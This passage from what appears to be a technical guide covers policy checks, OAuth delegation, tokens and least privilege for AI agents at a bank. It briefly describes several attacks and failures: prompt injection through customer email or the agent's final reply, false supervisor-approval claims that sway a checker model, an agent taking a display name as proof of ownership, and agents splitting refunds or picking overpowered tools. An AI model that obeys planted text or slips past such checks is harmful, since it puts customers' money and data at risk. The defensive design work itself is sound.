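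VeriWeave reached the reference decision in 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services, and allowed nothing that it should have stopped. A simple role-based system wrongly allowed about half of all cases. But this comparison is weak evidence of how good the role-based system is in general, because the cases were built around evidence and review, which it had no means to represent. Tests with parts of VeriWeave removed are more informative. It wrongly allowed 29% of all cases without the evidence check, 21% without the priority of deny, and 13% without the rule that unknown actions go to review.

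Another test used 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, covering public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people judged every case independently, without seeing any system's answers, and agreed on all 150: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. Their full agreement suggests that the cases were clearer than many that banks handle. VeriWeave, Open Policy Agent and Cedar made the same number of errors. Each sent 30 of the 80 allowable cases to review and wrongly allowed none.

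Those 30 needless reviews came from the policy more than from the engines. All three engines ran equivalent rules, and the developers had marked the same 30 cases for review before the annotators saw them. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the two annotators more often, matching them in 146 cases. It sent one case to review that it should have allowed and three that it should have denied. Like the engines, it wrongly allowed none.

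### Rules that depend on the conversation

Ana's refund is easy to check because the amount is in the tool call, but her change of address is harder. Suppose bank policy requires the agent to read the new address back to her and get her confirmation before it changes the record. The tool call contains only a customer number and an address, so it is the same whether Ana confirmed the address or never answered.

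A checker that sees only the call must therefore be wrong some of the time, however clever it is. Kang and colleagues work out by how much. Let *p*(*H*, *A*) be the probability that call *A* complies with policy, given the history *H* of the conversation and earlier lookups. The expected squared error of a checker that sees only *A* exceeds that of the best checker that also sees *H* by at least

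E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)],

which is how much the probability varies between histories that lead to the same call, averaged over calls. If half of all address changes follow a confirmation and half do not, *p* is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The variance is 0.25, and the checker might as well toss a coin.

The number of requirements that depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup varies by policy. Kang and colleagues split the τ²-bench airline manual into 43 requirements and found 29 of this kind. A conventional rule engine connected to the booking system could check ten of the 29, because they need only a record, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the agent and the customer said to each other: whether the agent listed the details of a booking before making it, whether the customer said yes, or what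 reason the customer gave for cancelling.

Checking tool calls without the dialogue can also make an agent perform worse. The same study tested ToolGuard, a set of code checks on tool calls that has no access to the dialogue. GPT 5.4's pass^4 rose from 46% to 52%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 72% to 58% because ToolGuard blocked too many legitimate changes. The study also hid the dialogue from a model that checked calls, but let it see the policy and lookup results. None of the 104 runs that required a permitted change succeeded, compared with 26% when the model could see the dialogue.

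### PolicyGuard, PolicyGuide and FORGE

PolicyGuard uses a second language model to check each write action the agent attempts. This model receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation so far and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing. For Ana's address, the message might be "The customer has not confirmed the new address. Read it back and ask." PolicyGuard does not check read-only calls.

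On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues found that adding PolicyGuard raised pass^4 from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all four tries, all three agents then correctly handled every task that called for a refusal. On tasks that required a permitted change, two of the three did no better than before. PolicyGuard mostly improves refusals, and it can't do much for an agent that never attempts the correct call.

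*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tries to fix this by checking earlier. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and asking for confirmation. During the conversation, a second model runs before the agent answers each customer message. It tracks each open request's position in the graph, finds the first incomplete step, and gives it to the agent as the next step. Ana's message would open three requests at once, and the second model might find the refund ready for approval while the address still needs her confirmation.

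With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide raised average pass^4 over the three fields from 42% to 62%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the airline and telecom tasks, as the retail gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The evaluation also covered the order of steps in 160 telecom runs. The agent reached the right outcome by a fully correct procedure in 17.5% of runs without PolicyGuide and 56.2% with it. The order matters to a bank because an agent that changes the right address without first identifying the customer has still broken the rules.

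But PolicyGuide advises more than it enforces. It blocks the first write action that the graph doesn't yet permit, then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message, so an agent can ignore the guidance and repeat the call. If the checking model fails with an error, the agent carries on unchecked.

FORGE instead uses fixed rules. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks the rules against this graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, in which each rule derives a conclusion from a list of conditions. One airline rule denies a booking if it includes checked bags and the customer never asked for any.

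Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average pass^4 rose from 58.0% to 67.3% on the airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 34% to 62% on the airline tasks, while Gemini fell from 76% to 68%. Some of Gemini's fall may be due to chance, since results also changed slightly where FORGE never blocked anything. Where it did block something, airline pass^4 rose by 45.5 points on average, so agents often recovered after a refusal.

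| | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks | A language model | A language model with a graph of steps | Fixed rules over the history of events |
| When | Before each write action | Before the agent answers each customer message | Before each action it intercepts |
| Airline pass^4 | 46% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 58.0% → 67.3% |
| Retail pass^4 | 59.6% → 60.5% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |
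| Telecom pass^4 | 19.3% → 20.2% | 19.3% → 61.4% | Not tested |

The figures for PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide are for GPT 5.4 only, and FORGE's are averages over three other models with a different simulated customer, so only the change within each column means much. Even that change needs careful interpretation for telecom. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out because the best published pass rate was already above 98%, yet GPT 5.4's pass rate per try was only 38% in the PolicyGuide experiments. PolicyGuide's increase from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecom may therefore be largely due to a weak starting point.

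FORGE can check for consent, but the check is only as good as its rules. Its airline policy accepts a confirmation from any of the customer's earlier messages, even one that doesn't refer to the booking in question. If Ana's bank copied that rule, her "yes, please" to the refund would also count as consent to the address change. The retail policy is stricter and can tie a confirmation to a particular order. Somebody has to anticipate each such problem and write a rule for it.

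### Fixed rules or a model as the checker

A fixed rule engine is fast and always returns the same decision for the same inputs. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, whereas Gemma took 1.34 seconds per case in the VeriWeave tests. PolicyGuide's checks cost about $0.40 per conversation. A bank can also analyse fixed rules before using them, for example to find contradictions.

The main objection to fixed rules is that they can't interpret free text, so they either miss what happened in the conversation or block too much. The 30 needless reviews and ToolGuard's effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 both support this. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reply that a needless review takes up Jonas's time, while a wrongly allowed action can send money out of the bank. Staff can also make an overcautious rule more specific once they see which cases it catches. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn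 that staff who face too many reviews may bypass the check or approve mechanically.

A model can judge whether Ana agreed to something, but it may have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. It can misread a message, and a customer can try to persuade it. Kang and colleagues tested this with false claims that a supervisor had approved the request. With the PolicyGuard checker, the share of tasks refused correctly in all four tries fell from 100% to 87.5%, compared with 75% for the agent alone. The checker still helped, but the customer's words could sway it. A customer's words cannot change the outcome of a rule that depends only on the amount of a refund.

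Kang and colleagues answer that a policy can also be misread under fixed rules, but earlier, when somebody translates it into code. They audited the checklist that a language model had written for PolicyGuard. It covered 34 of the 43 airline requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all, and it repeatedly listed a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy allowed four. A rule engine with that mistake would enforce it on every customer, whereas PolicyGuard's checker at least has the original policy alongside the checklist. Kang and colleagues also found that a separate checker works better than asking the agent to review its own call with the same information. Self-review raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 only to 50%.

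On this evidence, a bank would do best to divide the work between fixed rules and a model. The rules can handle amounts, account numbers, identities and the age of data. The model can judge whether the conversation meets the remaining requirements, and it should be able to stop an action but not lift a restriction that the rules impose. Whatever Ana wrote about a supervisor's approval, the €180 would then still wait for Jonas. For the address, the bank could avoid interpreting text by having the agent send Ana a form in the banking app. If she consents by pressing "confirm", any rule engine can check that.

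### What enforcement cannot repair

The enforcement layer applies the policy as written, including its mistakes. If the bank's €100 rule applies to each refund separately, an agent could return Ana's €180 as two refunds of €90 without anyone's approval, and the enforcement layer would be working correctly. FORGE could apply a rule to the total, but someone at the bank would first have to notice that the existing rule allows split refunds. In a test with a coding agent, Palumbo and colleagues used a rule on the total to block further edits once unchecked changes exceeded 1,000 lines.

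A correct rule can still give the wrong result if its inputs are false or incomplete. The rule on old income data compares today's date with the date on Ana's record. If a clerk saved the record again last month without updating the income, the four-year-old figure looks new and the rule lets it through. An agent can cause a similar failure by omitting evidence. VeriWeave sends contradictory evidence to review, but it may find no contradiction if the agent submits the two charges and leaves out the shop's note that Ana bought two items. The decision point is more reliable when it fetches such facts from the bank's own systems instead of accepting them from the agent.

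Finally, a check only affects actions that pass through it. PolicyGuard checks write actions made through tools, so it wouldn't stop the agent from opening Ben's personal record, or from promising Ana in an ordinary reply that the €180 was on its way. The Air Canada case shows why a promise matters even if no money has moved. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against prompt injection, the attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final text answer, which FORGE did not check in that set-up. The bank can close part of this gap by making every outgoing message a tool call. It also has to remove other routes to the same systems, such as a direct CRM login left over from an early pilot, because every call the agent makes with that login skips the rules.

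## Whose authority the agent acts under

A leftover CRM login lets the agent bypass the policy check and hides who acted. Even when a call goes through the check, the check needs reliable information about which agent is making the call and for whom. That information can't come from the model's output, because a sentence planted in a customer's email could lead the model to write that it is acting for the head of payments.

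Identification is the claim that a request comes from a particular person or program. Authentication tests that claim, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines what the person or program may do. When Jonas enters his username, he identifies himself. His passkey, a cryptographic key stored on his phone or computer, authenticates him. The bank's rules then authorise him to create refunds but not, say, to approve mortgages. An agent must also be identified, authenticated and authorised, and it often needs a reliable link to the person it is working for.

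### Own account, impersonation and delegation

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its own account, with the same permissions no matter who started the task. This suits work that nobody requested, such as a nightly search for duplicate charges. It works less well for Ana's refund, because if the agent's account can create refunds, a trainee who isn't allowed to create them can ask the agent to do it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

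Under impersonation, the agent acts with Jonas's authority and looks like Jonas to other systems. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the other person within the rights granted. The agent doesn't need Jonas's password, because a token that identifies only Jonas has the same effect. Impersonation stops the trainee, because the agent is now limited to the trainee's own rights. But it also produces the record that Ben complained about, in which Jonas appears to have made an address change he doesn't remember.

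Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as Jonas's representative, so each request identifies both of them. This lets the bank limit the agent to actions that both are allowed to take. Jonas is allowed to close accounts, but if the agent isn't, it can't close one for him.

| | Own account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the CRM | The agent | Jonas | The agent, acting for Jonas |
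| Upper limit on actions | The agent's permissions | Jonas's permissions | The permissions they share |
| Who answers for a wrong refund within the bank | The agent's owner | Jonas, even if he knew nothing of it | Jonas for what he delegated, the owner for how the agent behaved |

The last row shows a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but no standard prescribes it. The bank has to assign an owner to each agent and tell Jonas what he is responsible for. This division doesn't affect Ana's claim, which is against the bank.

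South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, but an agent may also need its own account. For example, the same agent could search for duplicate charges at night on its own authority and handle Ana's case on Jonas's behalf the next morning.

### OAuth step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for delegated access. It lets someone connect a calendar app to their email account without giving the app their password. In Ana's case, Jonas is the user and the agent is the client. The bank's authorisation server issues access tokens, short-lived digital credentials that record who may do what at which service. The payment system is the resource server, which accepts or rejects the tokens.

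Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, recommend OAuth's authorisation code flow when a user delegates to an agent. For Ana's refund, it would work like this:

1. The agent's program sends Jonas's browser to the authorisation server, with a request for permission to create refunds.
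2. Jonas signs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the agent's program a temporary code through Jonas's browser.
4. The program presents the code to the authorisation server and proves the agent's own identity with the agent's own credential.
5. The server checks its policy and issues a token that covers refunds at the payment system and nothing else.
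6. The program attaches the token to the tool call "create refund, €180", and the payment system checks it before acting.

Jonas and the agent authenticate separately, in steps 2 and 4. The agent never handles Jonas's passkey, and a thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the agent's credential.

Jonas doesn't have to repeat the sign-in for every customer. Within one firm, administrators can centrally set which tools an agent may use, and South expects this to reduce the fatigue of approving each tool separately. The nightly search has no user, so the agent can skip the first three steps and request a token for itself.

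These protections are fairly new in agent software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect models to tools, had no authentication in its initial design, according to South. Its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth with stricter security requirements.

### What an access token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short pieces of structured text with a digital signature. The main part of the agent's token might look like this:

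```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "jonas",
  "client_id": "spiffe://bank.example/agent/case-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "iat": 1793613600,
  "exp": 1793613900
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The server that issued the token | The bank's authorisation server |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | Jonas |
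| `client_id` (client) | The software that requested the token | The agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that may accept the token | The payment system, so the CRM should reject it |
| `scope` | The permitted type of action | Creating refunds |
| `iat` (issued at) | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 10:00 |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time after which the token is invalid | 10:05 |

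If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches and the payment system can reject the token. Theft is harder to detect because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. This is the main reason for the short lifetime.

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identifier in `client_id`, but that field can be ambiguous. If a vendor's platform registers once with the bank and then runs twenty agents, all twenty could have the same client identifier. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses this with a separate actor field, `act`. In this draft, `client_id` identifies the registered software, `sub` identifies the person who gave the authority, and the identifier inside `act` identifies whoever is using that authority.

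The example token is narrow by OAuth standards, but it does not specify Ana or €180. For five minutes, the agent could use it to request refunds of any size for any customer, with only the policy check to stop it.

### Token exchange

Jonas will often start the agent from inside the CRM, where he has already signed in. Token exchange lets the agent's program build on that sign-in. It sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which represents Jonas, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. If the server agrees, it returns a new token for that service, which can contain both identities:

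```
"sub": "jonas",
"act": { "sub": "spiffe://bank.example/agent/case-agent" }
```

RFC 8693 supports impersonation as well as delegation. The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether the new token identifies both parties. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise support for token exchange even if its agent appears in the CRM as Jonas.

An agent can also easily request more access than it needs. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of scope and service. If the agent requests "read" and "write" at both the CRM and the payment system, it is requesting four permissions, even if it only needs to read from the CRM and write to the payment system. It could avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

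Services can also use token exchange when they call each other. If the payment system needs something from the bank's ledger, it can exchange the agent's token for one that only the ledger accepts. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the original token, because each additional service that handles it is another place it could be stolen.

### Transaction tokens

A transaction token adds the details that the access token lacked. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, define it as a short-lived signed token that carries fixed information about one transaction through all the internal services that process it. Their example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For Ana, the payment system's entry point would receive the agent's access token and exchange it for a transaction token with contents such as these:

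```
"txn": "refund-7c21",
"sub": "jonas",
"scope": "refund.create",
"tctx": {
  "action": "refund",
  "amount": "180.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "account": "ana-ben-joint"
}
```

The entry point passes this token to fraud screening, which passes it unchanged to the ledger. If an attacker controls the fraud screening service and changes the amount in the token to €1,800, the signature no longer matches. If the attacker leaves the token alone but requests €1,800 from the ledger, the ledger can detect the mismatch only by comparing the request with the token.

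The transaction token protects the amount only after the token is issued. If the model misreads €18 as €180 and the policy check allows that amount, the token will preserve the wrong amount.

A transaction token also doesn't prevent replay, in which someone sends the same valid token twice. For Ana this could mean two refunds of €180. Each token has a unique transaction number, `txn`, so the ledger can record the numbers and reject repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues admit that this isn't always feasible, for instance when several copies of a service run in parallel without shared memory. They therefore want tokens to last minutes at most. If a refund waits two hours for Jonas's approval, a token issued beforehand would expire, so the bank should issue the token after the approval.

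Transaction tokens work only inside one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls. Their specification is still a draft. By August 2026 the responsible IETF group had reached consensus on the text and planned to submit it for approval in December. The base version identifies the user and the internal service that asked for the token, but has no dedicated field for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal, adds the `act` field to identify the agent.

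### How the agent proves its own identity

In step 4 of the OAuth sequence, the agent presented "its own credential". Many firms would use an API key for this, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern", a common solution that engineers should avoid. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and the key doesn't identify who is using it. It also tends to stay valid for a long time because replacing it is a nuisance.

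Their alternative starts from the view that an agent is a *workload*, the usual term for a running piece of software. Banks already have to identify thousands of workloads, such as the services that process card payments. The draft applies the same methods to agents:

- Each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists.
- A credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key, so that the agent can prove the identifier is its own.
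- The credential has an expiry time and should be short-lived.
- The language model has no access to any credential.

The identifier in Ana's case, `spiffe://bank.example/agent/case-agent`, follows SPIFFE, an established framework for workload identity. `bank.example` is the bank's trust domain, and the path after it identifies the workload. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is developing a more general standard that accepts SPIFFE identifiers.

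When the agent's program starts, a provisioning service checks evidence such as where the program is running and whether anyone has modified it. If the evidence is satisfactory, the service issues a credential and renews it automatically before it expires. Someone who copied the credential without the matching private key couldn't use it to pose as the agent.

Keeping credentials from the model is simple in principle. The model outputs "create refund, €180", and the surrounding program adds the token. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can't make the model reveal the token, because it was never in the model's input. But the attacker may still get the model to request a harmful refund, and the program would attach a valid token to that request. Because the token only proves that the request came from the bank's agent, stopping the refund requires a policy check or a person.

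The WIMSE group adopted the July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September had replaced it with a draft of its own. Parts of the work it builds on are also unfinished. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, 2026), which covers the format of the credentials, was still a draft in October. A bank doesn't have to wait for these documents, since SPIFFE and OAuth are already in wide use, but it may have to adjust details later.

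### Work that continues after Jonas leaves

Suppose Jonas starts the agent on Ana's case at 16:50 and goes home at 17:00. At 19:00 the shop confirms that the second charge was a mistake. The agent is ready to create the refund, but its access token has already expired.

OAuth supports this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets the agent get new access tokens while Jonas is away. Jones and colleagues mention such cases as a reason to issue one. But the agent would then be acting in Jonas's name when he can't notice or stop a mistake. If it switched to its own account instead, the record would no longer connect the refund to anyone on the case. The agent could also wait for a colleague on the evening shift to take over and delegate to it afresh, which takes longer but identifies someone who is present.

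A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep reading and drafting under its own limited account, and hold write actions until someone on duty approves them. This makes little difference to Ana, because her refund needs approval anyway. Standards bodies have not settled the matter. According to IETF minutes from July 2026, a speaker proposed a way for agents to keep access to a user's data without refresh tokens. Others named several existing mechanisms that might already do this, and some doubted that the problem was the group's to solve.

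It is more urgent if Jonas doesn't come back. Suppose the bank dismisses him at 14:00 and disables his account at once. He can't sign in again, but a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will still accept tokens issued before then. A five-minute token issued just before 14:00 works until almost 14:05.

Token exchange can extend this. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. Tulshibagwale and colleagues even allow a transaction token to outlast the token it came from, if the bank's policy permits. If nobody checks Jonas's status along the way, a chain of *k* tokens with lifetimes *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ can keep his authority alive for up to

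*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ.

Three five-minute tokens could last until nearly 14:15. That may be tolerable, but a thirty-day refresh token would not be, so the bank has to cancel refresh tokens when it disables the account.

To shorten the gap, the bank can have services check with the authorisation server that a token is still active each time they receive one for a risky action. The authorisation server can also notify other systems when it disables an account, using a standard called the Shared Signals Framework. Kasselman and colleagues require systems that receive such a notice to stop using the affected tokens without undue delay.

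If Jonas also owned an agent, that agent's own account keeps working after he leaves. Someone has to take over as owner, or no one will be accountable for the agent's next wrong refund.

### Several agents, several users

The agent on Ana's case might pass the change of address to a second agent that specialises in customer details. If the second agent uses the first one's credential, the CRM can't tell them apart. The July minutes describe this as an existing problem. According to them, sub-agents carry the identity of the main agent that started them, and a compromise of that agent can affect the whole chain.

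Token exchange can represent the chain by nesting one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "jonas",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://bank.example/agent/address-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://bank.example/agent/case-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner actor came before it. Under RFC 8693, the CRM must base its access decision on Jonas and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The bank therefore can't use the inner actor to enforce a rule such as "accept address changes only if they come through the case agent".

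The inner field may not be reliable anyway. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over successive exchanges. Their draft sets out six ways to do so, which suggests that agreement is not close. South raises the related concern that authority may not narrow as it passes down the chain. The address agent needs permission to change only one address, but the nested fields don't limit it to that, so the bank's authorisation server has to refuse anything broader.

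Deciding whose authority applies is harder still when an agent serves a whole team. Suppose it works in a chat channel with Jonas, his manager and a trainee, and all three give it instructions on the same case. If the agent has every permission that any of them has, the trainee can use the manager's authority. If it has only the permissions they all share, adding the trainee stops it from creating refunds for anyone. South says no popular protocol supports agents shared this way.

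For write actions, the bank can avoid the dilemma by having the agent act under the authority of whoever gave the instruction. If Jonas requested a refund, the agent would use a token with Jonas as its subject, and the trainee's identical request would fail. This works less well if the trainee suggests the refund, the manager adds "yes, and check the other card too", and the agent acts on both messages. Somebody then has to give a clear instruction in their own name.

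Carleton (2026) observes in *Workload Authorization Grant* that the person who creates a team agent for a channel usually has no right to issue credentials for the systems the agent will use. Firms therefore tend to give all their agents one shared credential, which makes it impossible to tell which agent took a given action.

In Carleton's proposal, an administrator sets the CRM's authorisation server to trust the agent platform. This is done once, and new agents need no separate registration. The platform then signs a statement for each agent that includes an identifier it never reuses. The proposal covers only agents that act on their own authority, so the bank would know which channel's agent acted but not which person asked. Carleton, who works at the AI company Anthropic, presents the proposal as an exploratory draft that doesn't represent the company's position.

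### Existing standards or new agent identities

The approaches so far extend standards for ordinary software. An alternative is to design a new type of identity for agents, on the grounds that they choose their own steps and may act for several people. South worries that if each vendor does this separately, the bank would have to connect its CRM to each vendor's system, and each system would have its own weaknesses.

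Kasselman and colleagues likewise want to reuse what exists and add only the missing pieces. At a meeting in June, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), most speakers supported the work. Yaron Sheffer also supported it but said the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". He was unsure whether a firm could rely on WIMSE alone or would also need OAuth for essential parts. In July, one participant opposed adopting the draft for now because it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

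These criticisms of the draft are fair, but they only weakly support creating a new type of identity. The difficult examples above arise because the bank hasn't decided who is responsible for a case after 17:00, or because the standards represent relationships between several agents and people poorly. A new identifier wouldn't fix either problem, or the existing mechanisms' poor handling of approvals in the middle of a task, which Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge.

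A better argument for something new comes from a question that Booth and colleagues ask in NIST's concept paper. Security engineers try to give software only the permissions it needs, but how can they do this for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict? This is fairly easy at Ana's bank, because the agent has a handful of tools and each can have its own narrow token. It is much harder for a general assistant that can operate any program on an employee's screen. South notes that such agents bypass controls on interfaces altogether, since they click the same buttons a person would.

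NIST is also starting from existing standards. Its concept paper lists candidates for a demonstration project, including OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. The paper concentrates on agents inside a firm and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned.

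In its announcement of Frontier, OpenAI (2026) explains that the platform can manage agents that a firm built itself or bought elsewhere, as well as OpenAI's own. The Spanish bank BBVA was among the customers that piloted the approach. The announcement does not specify what form each agent's identity takes, or whether an agent working for an employee appears in other systems as itself, as the employee or as both.

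Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025. It gives agents identities in Entra, the directory where many firms keep their staff accounts. Administrators can apply access rules to an agent much as they do to an employee, and name a human sponsor who is responsible for it. An agent can act on its own authority or on behalf of a signed-in user.

Neither product controls what an older CRM does with the identities it receives. If the CRM has only one "changed by" field, it may store Jonas's name and discard the agent's, even if the token contained both. Before the bank relies on either product, it could have the agent change the address on a test account and check whose name the CRM records.

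## Which customer records and fields the agent may reach

Even if the CRM correctly records that the agent is acting for Jonas, the bank still has to decide which records the agent may open for him. To find Ana's double charge, the agent needs only a few weeks of transactions on one account, but a case handler's login may give access to every customer's records.

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program gets only the access its work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this principle to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Nobody could reset an employee's permissions before every task, so firms instead gave each role access to everything it might need, and much of that access goes unused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for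 Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

### Why least privilege is hard for an agent

An engineer can list every table that a payroll program reads, but can't do the same for an agent, because its steps depend on what the customer writes and what the agent finds along the way. Ana's complaint might need only her recent transactions, or it might need an earlier case about the same shop. If the bank grants in advance everything that any complaint could need, the agent will have more access than it needs in almost every case. South concludes that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

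The bank can't let the agent decide what it may reach either. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), earlier research found that coding agents often leave out permissions a task needs and include ones it doesn't. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Agents do have one advantage over employees here. Their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out a fresh set of permissions each time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a firm can set limits. For Ana's case they might look like this:

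| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | No tool for closing accounts |
| Individual calls | No refund call until the agent has found the double charge |
| Arguments of a call | The transaction search accepts only the joint account |
| Data returned | The result leaves out internal notes |
| Delegation to another agent | The address agent gets Ana's address but no transactions |

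Limits on which fields an agent can read are easy to overlook. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a test in which an agent compared a customer's email and billing address with the database. The lookup also returned the customer's internal risk level, watchlist status and staff notes on past refunds. The agent reminded itself in its reasoning not to share these, but it didn't need them to check the email and address. A lookup that returned only "match" or "no match" would have removed the risk of sharing them.

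### The agent's grant, the user's grant and the purpose

A workable rule for the bank is that the agent may reach something only if its own permissions, the user's permissions and the purpose of the case all allow it. In set notation,

*R* = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *P*,

where *A* is what the agent's grant covers, *U* is what the user's grant covers and *P* is what the case requires. Each element of these sets combines an operation, a record and a field, such as "read, Ana, income".

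Delegation already supplies the overlap of *A* and *U*. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) first check whether a role may use a tool, then filter the records the tool returns. In their system, a store manager's agent can search for support tickets but finds only those of the manager's own store. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue for *P*, saying that an agent's rights should follow its current task rather than simply last as long as its session.

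The rule gives these results for Ana's case:

| Request | Agent's grant | Jonas's grant | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent transactions on the joint account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read Ana's income | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read Ben's salary | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a fraud investigator's file on Ana | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Close the joint account | No | Yes | No | Refused |

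The first two conditions would not stop the agent from reading Ben's salary. The agent prepares credit decisions and Jonas handles them, so both may read customers' incomes. But Ana is asking for a higher limit on her own card, which the bank assesses on her own finances. The GDPR supports refusing access to Ben's salary, because it limits the personal data a firm processes to what is necessary for the purpose.

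The agent can see the joint account because Ana is one of its holders and her complaint is about it. That access also exposes Ben's purchases. The bank can limit this by having the agent search for €180 charges in the past month instead of loading the whole history.

The purpose of access has to come from a reliable source, because prompt injection could broaden it if the model derives it from everything it has read. Zheng and colleagues let a language model draft short-lived permissions, which a fixed program checks before any action takes effect. A bank could more simply keep a fixed list of fields for each type of case, so that the model chooses only the type. A message that mentions a credit limit would then give the agent access to an income field, but only for the customer whose case it is.

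### Salesforce's access controls

Salesforce divides access into three layers. Object permissions control access to whole types of record, such as cases or contacts. Field-level security hides particular fields. Sharing settings determine which individual records someone can open. Firms can start from a restrictive default and add exceptions by role or rule. In Agentforce, the company's agent product, an agent for employees uses the signed-in employee's permissions, while a customer service agent runs under its own user account.

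These layers cover *A* and *U* fairly well, but they don't handle Ben's salary. Field-level security applies to a field on every record of that type, so it can't hide Ben's salary while showing Ana's. Sharing settings could withhold Ben's whole record, but Jonas needs that record when Ben is the one complaining.

The bank therefore has to build the purpose into the agent's tools. Instead of a general search, it could provide a tool that takes a case number and returns the income of the customer who opened the case. The tool needs careful programming, because custom code in Salesforce can run in a mode that ignores the user's permissions.

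### Staff-facing and customer-facing agents

When Jonas uses the agent, he has already signed in, and *U* is his access. He is also responsible for checking that Ana's request really came from Ana. A customer-facing agent deals directly with whoever is typing, without someone like Jonas to check the request, and *U* should contain only that person's own data. Until the bank knows who the person is, *U* is empty and no customer record should open.

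An agent should never treat a name typed into the chat as proof of identity, however convincing the conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent accepted someone as its owner after that person changed their display name.

Suppose someone posing as Ana opens the bank's chat, gives her name and asks for her post to go to a new address. A sound design handles it like this:

1. The agent answers general questions, but every account tool refuses to run.
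2. The agent asks the impostor to sign in through the bank's app.
3. The impostor can't sign in, and learns neither Ana's current address nor whether she is a customer.
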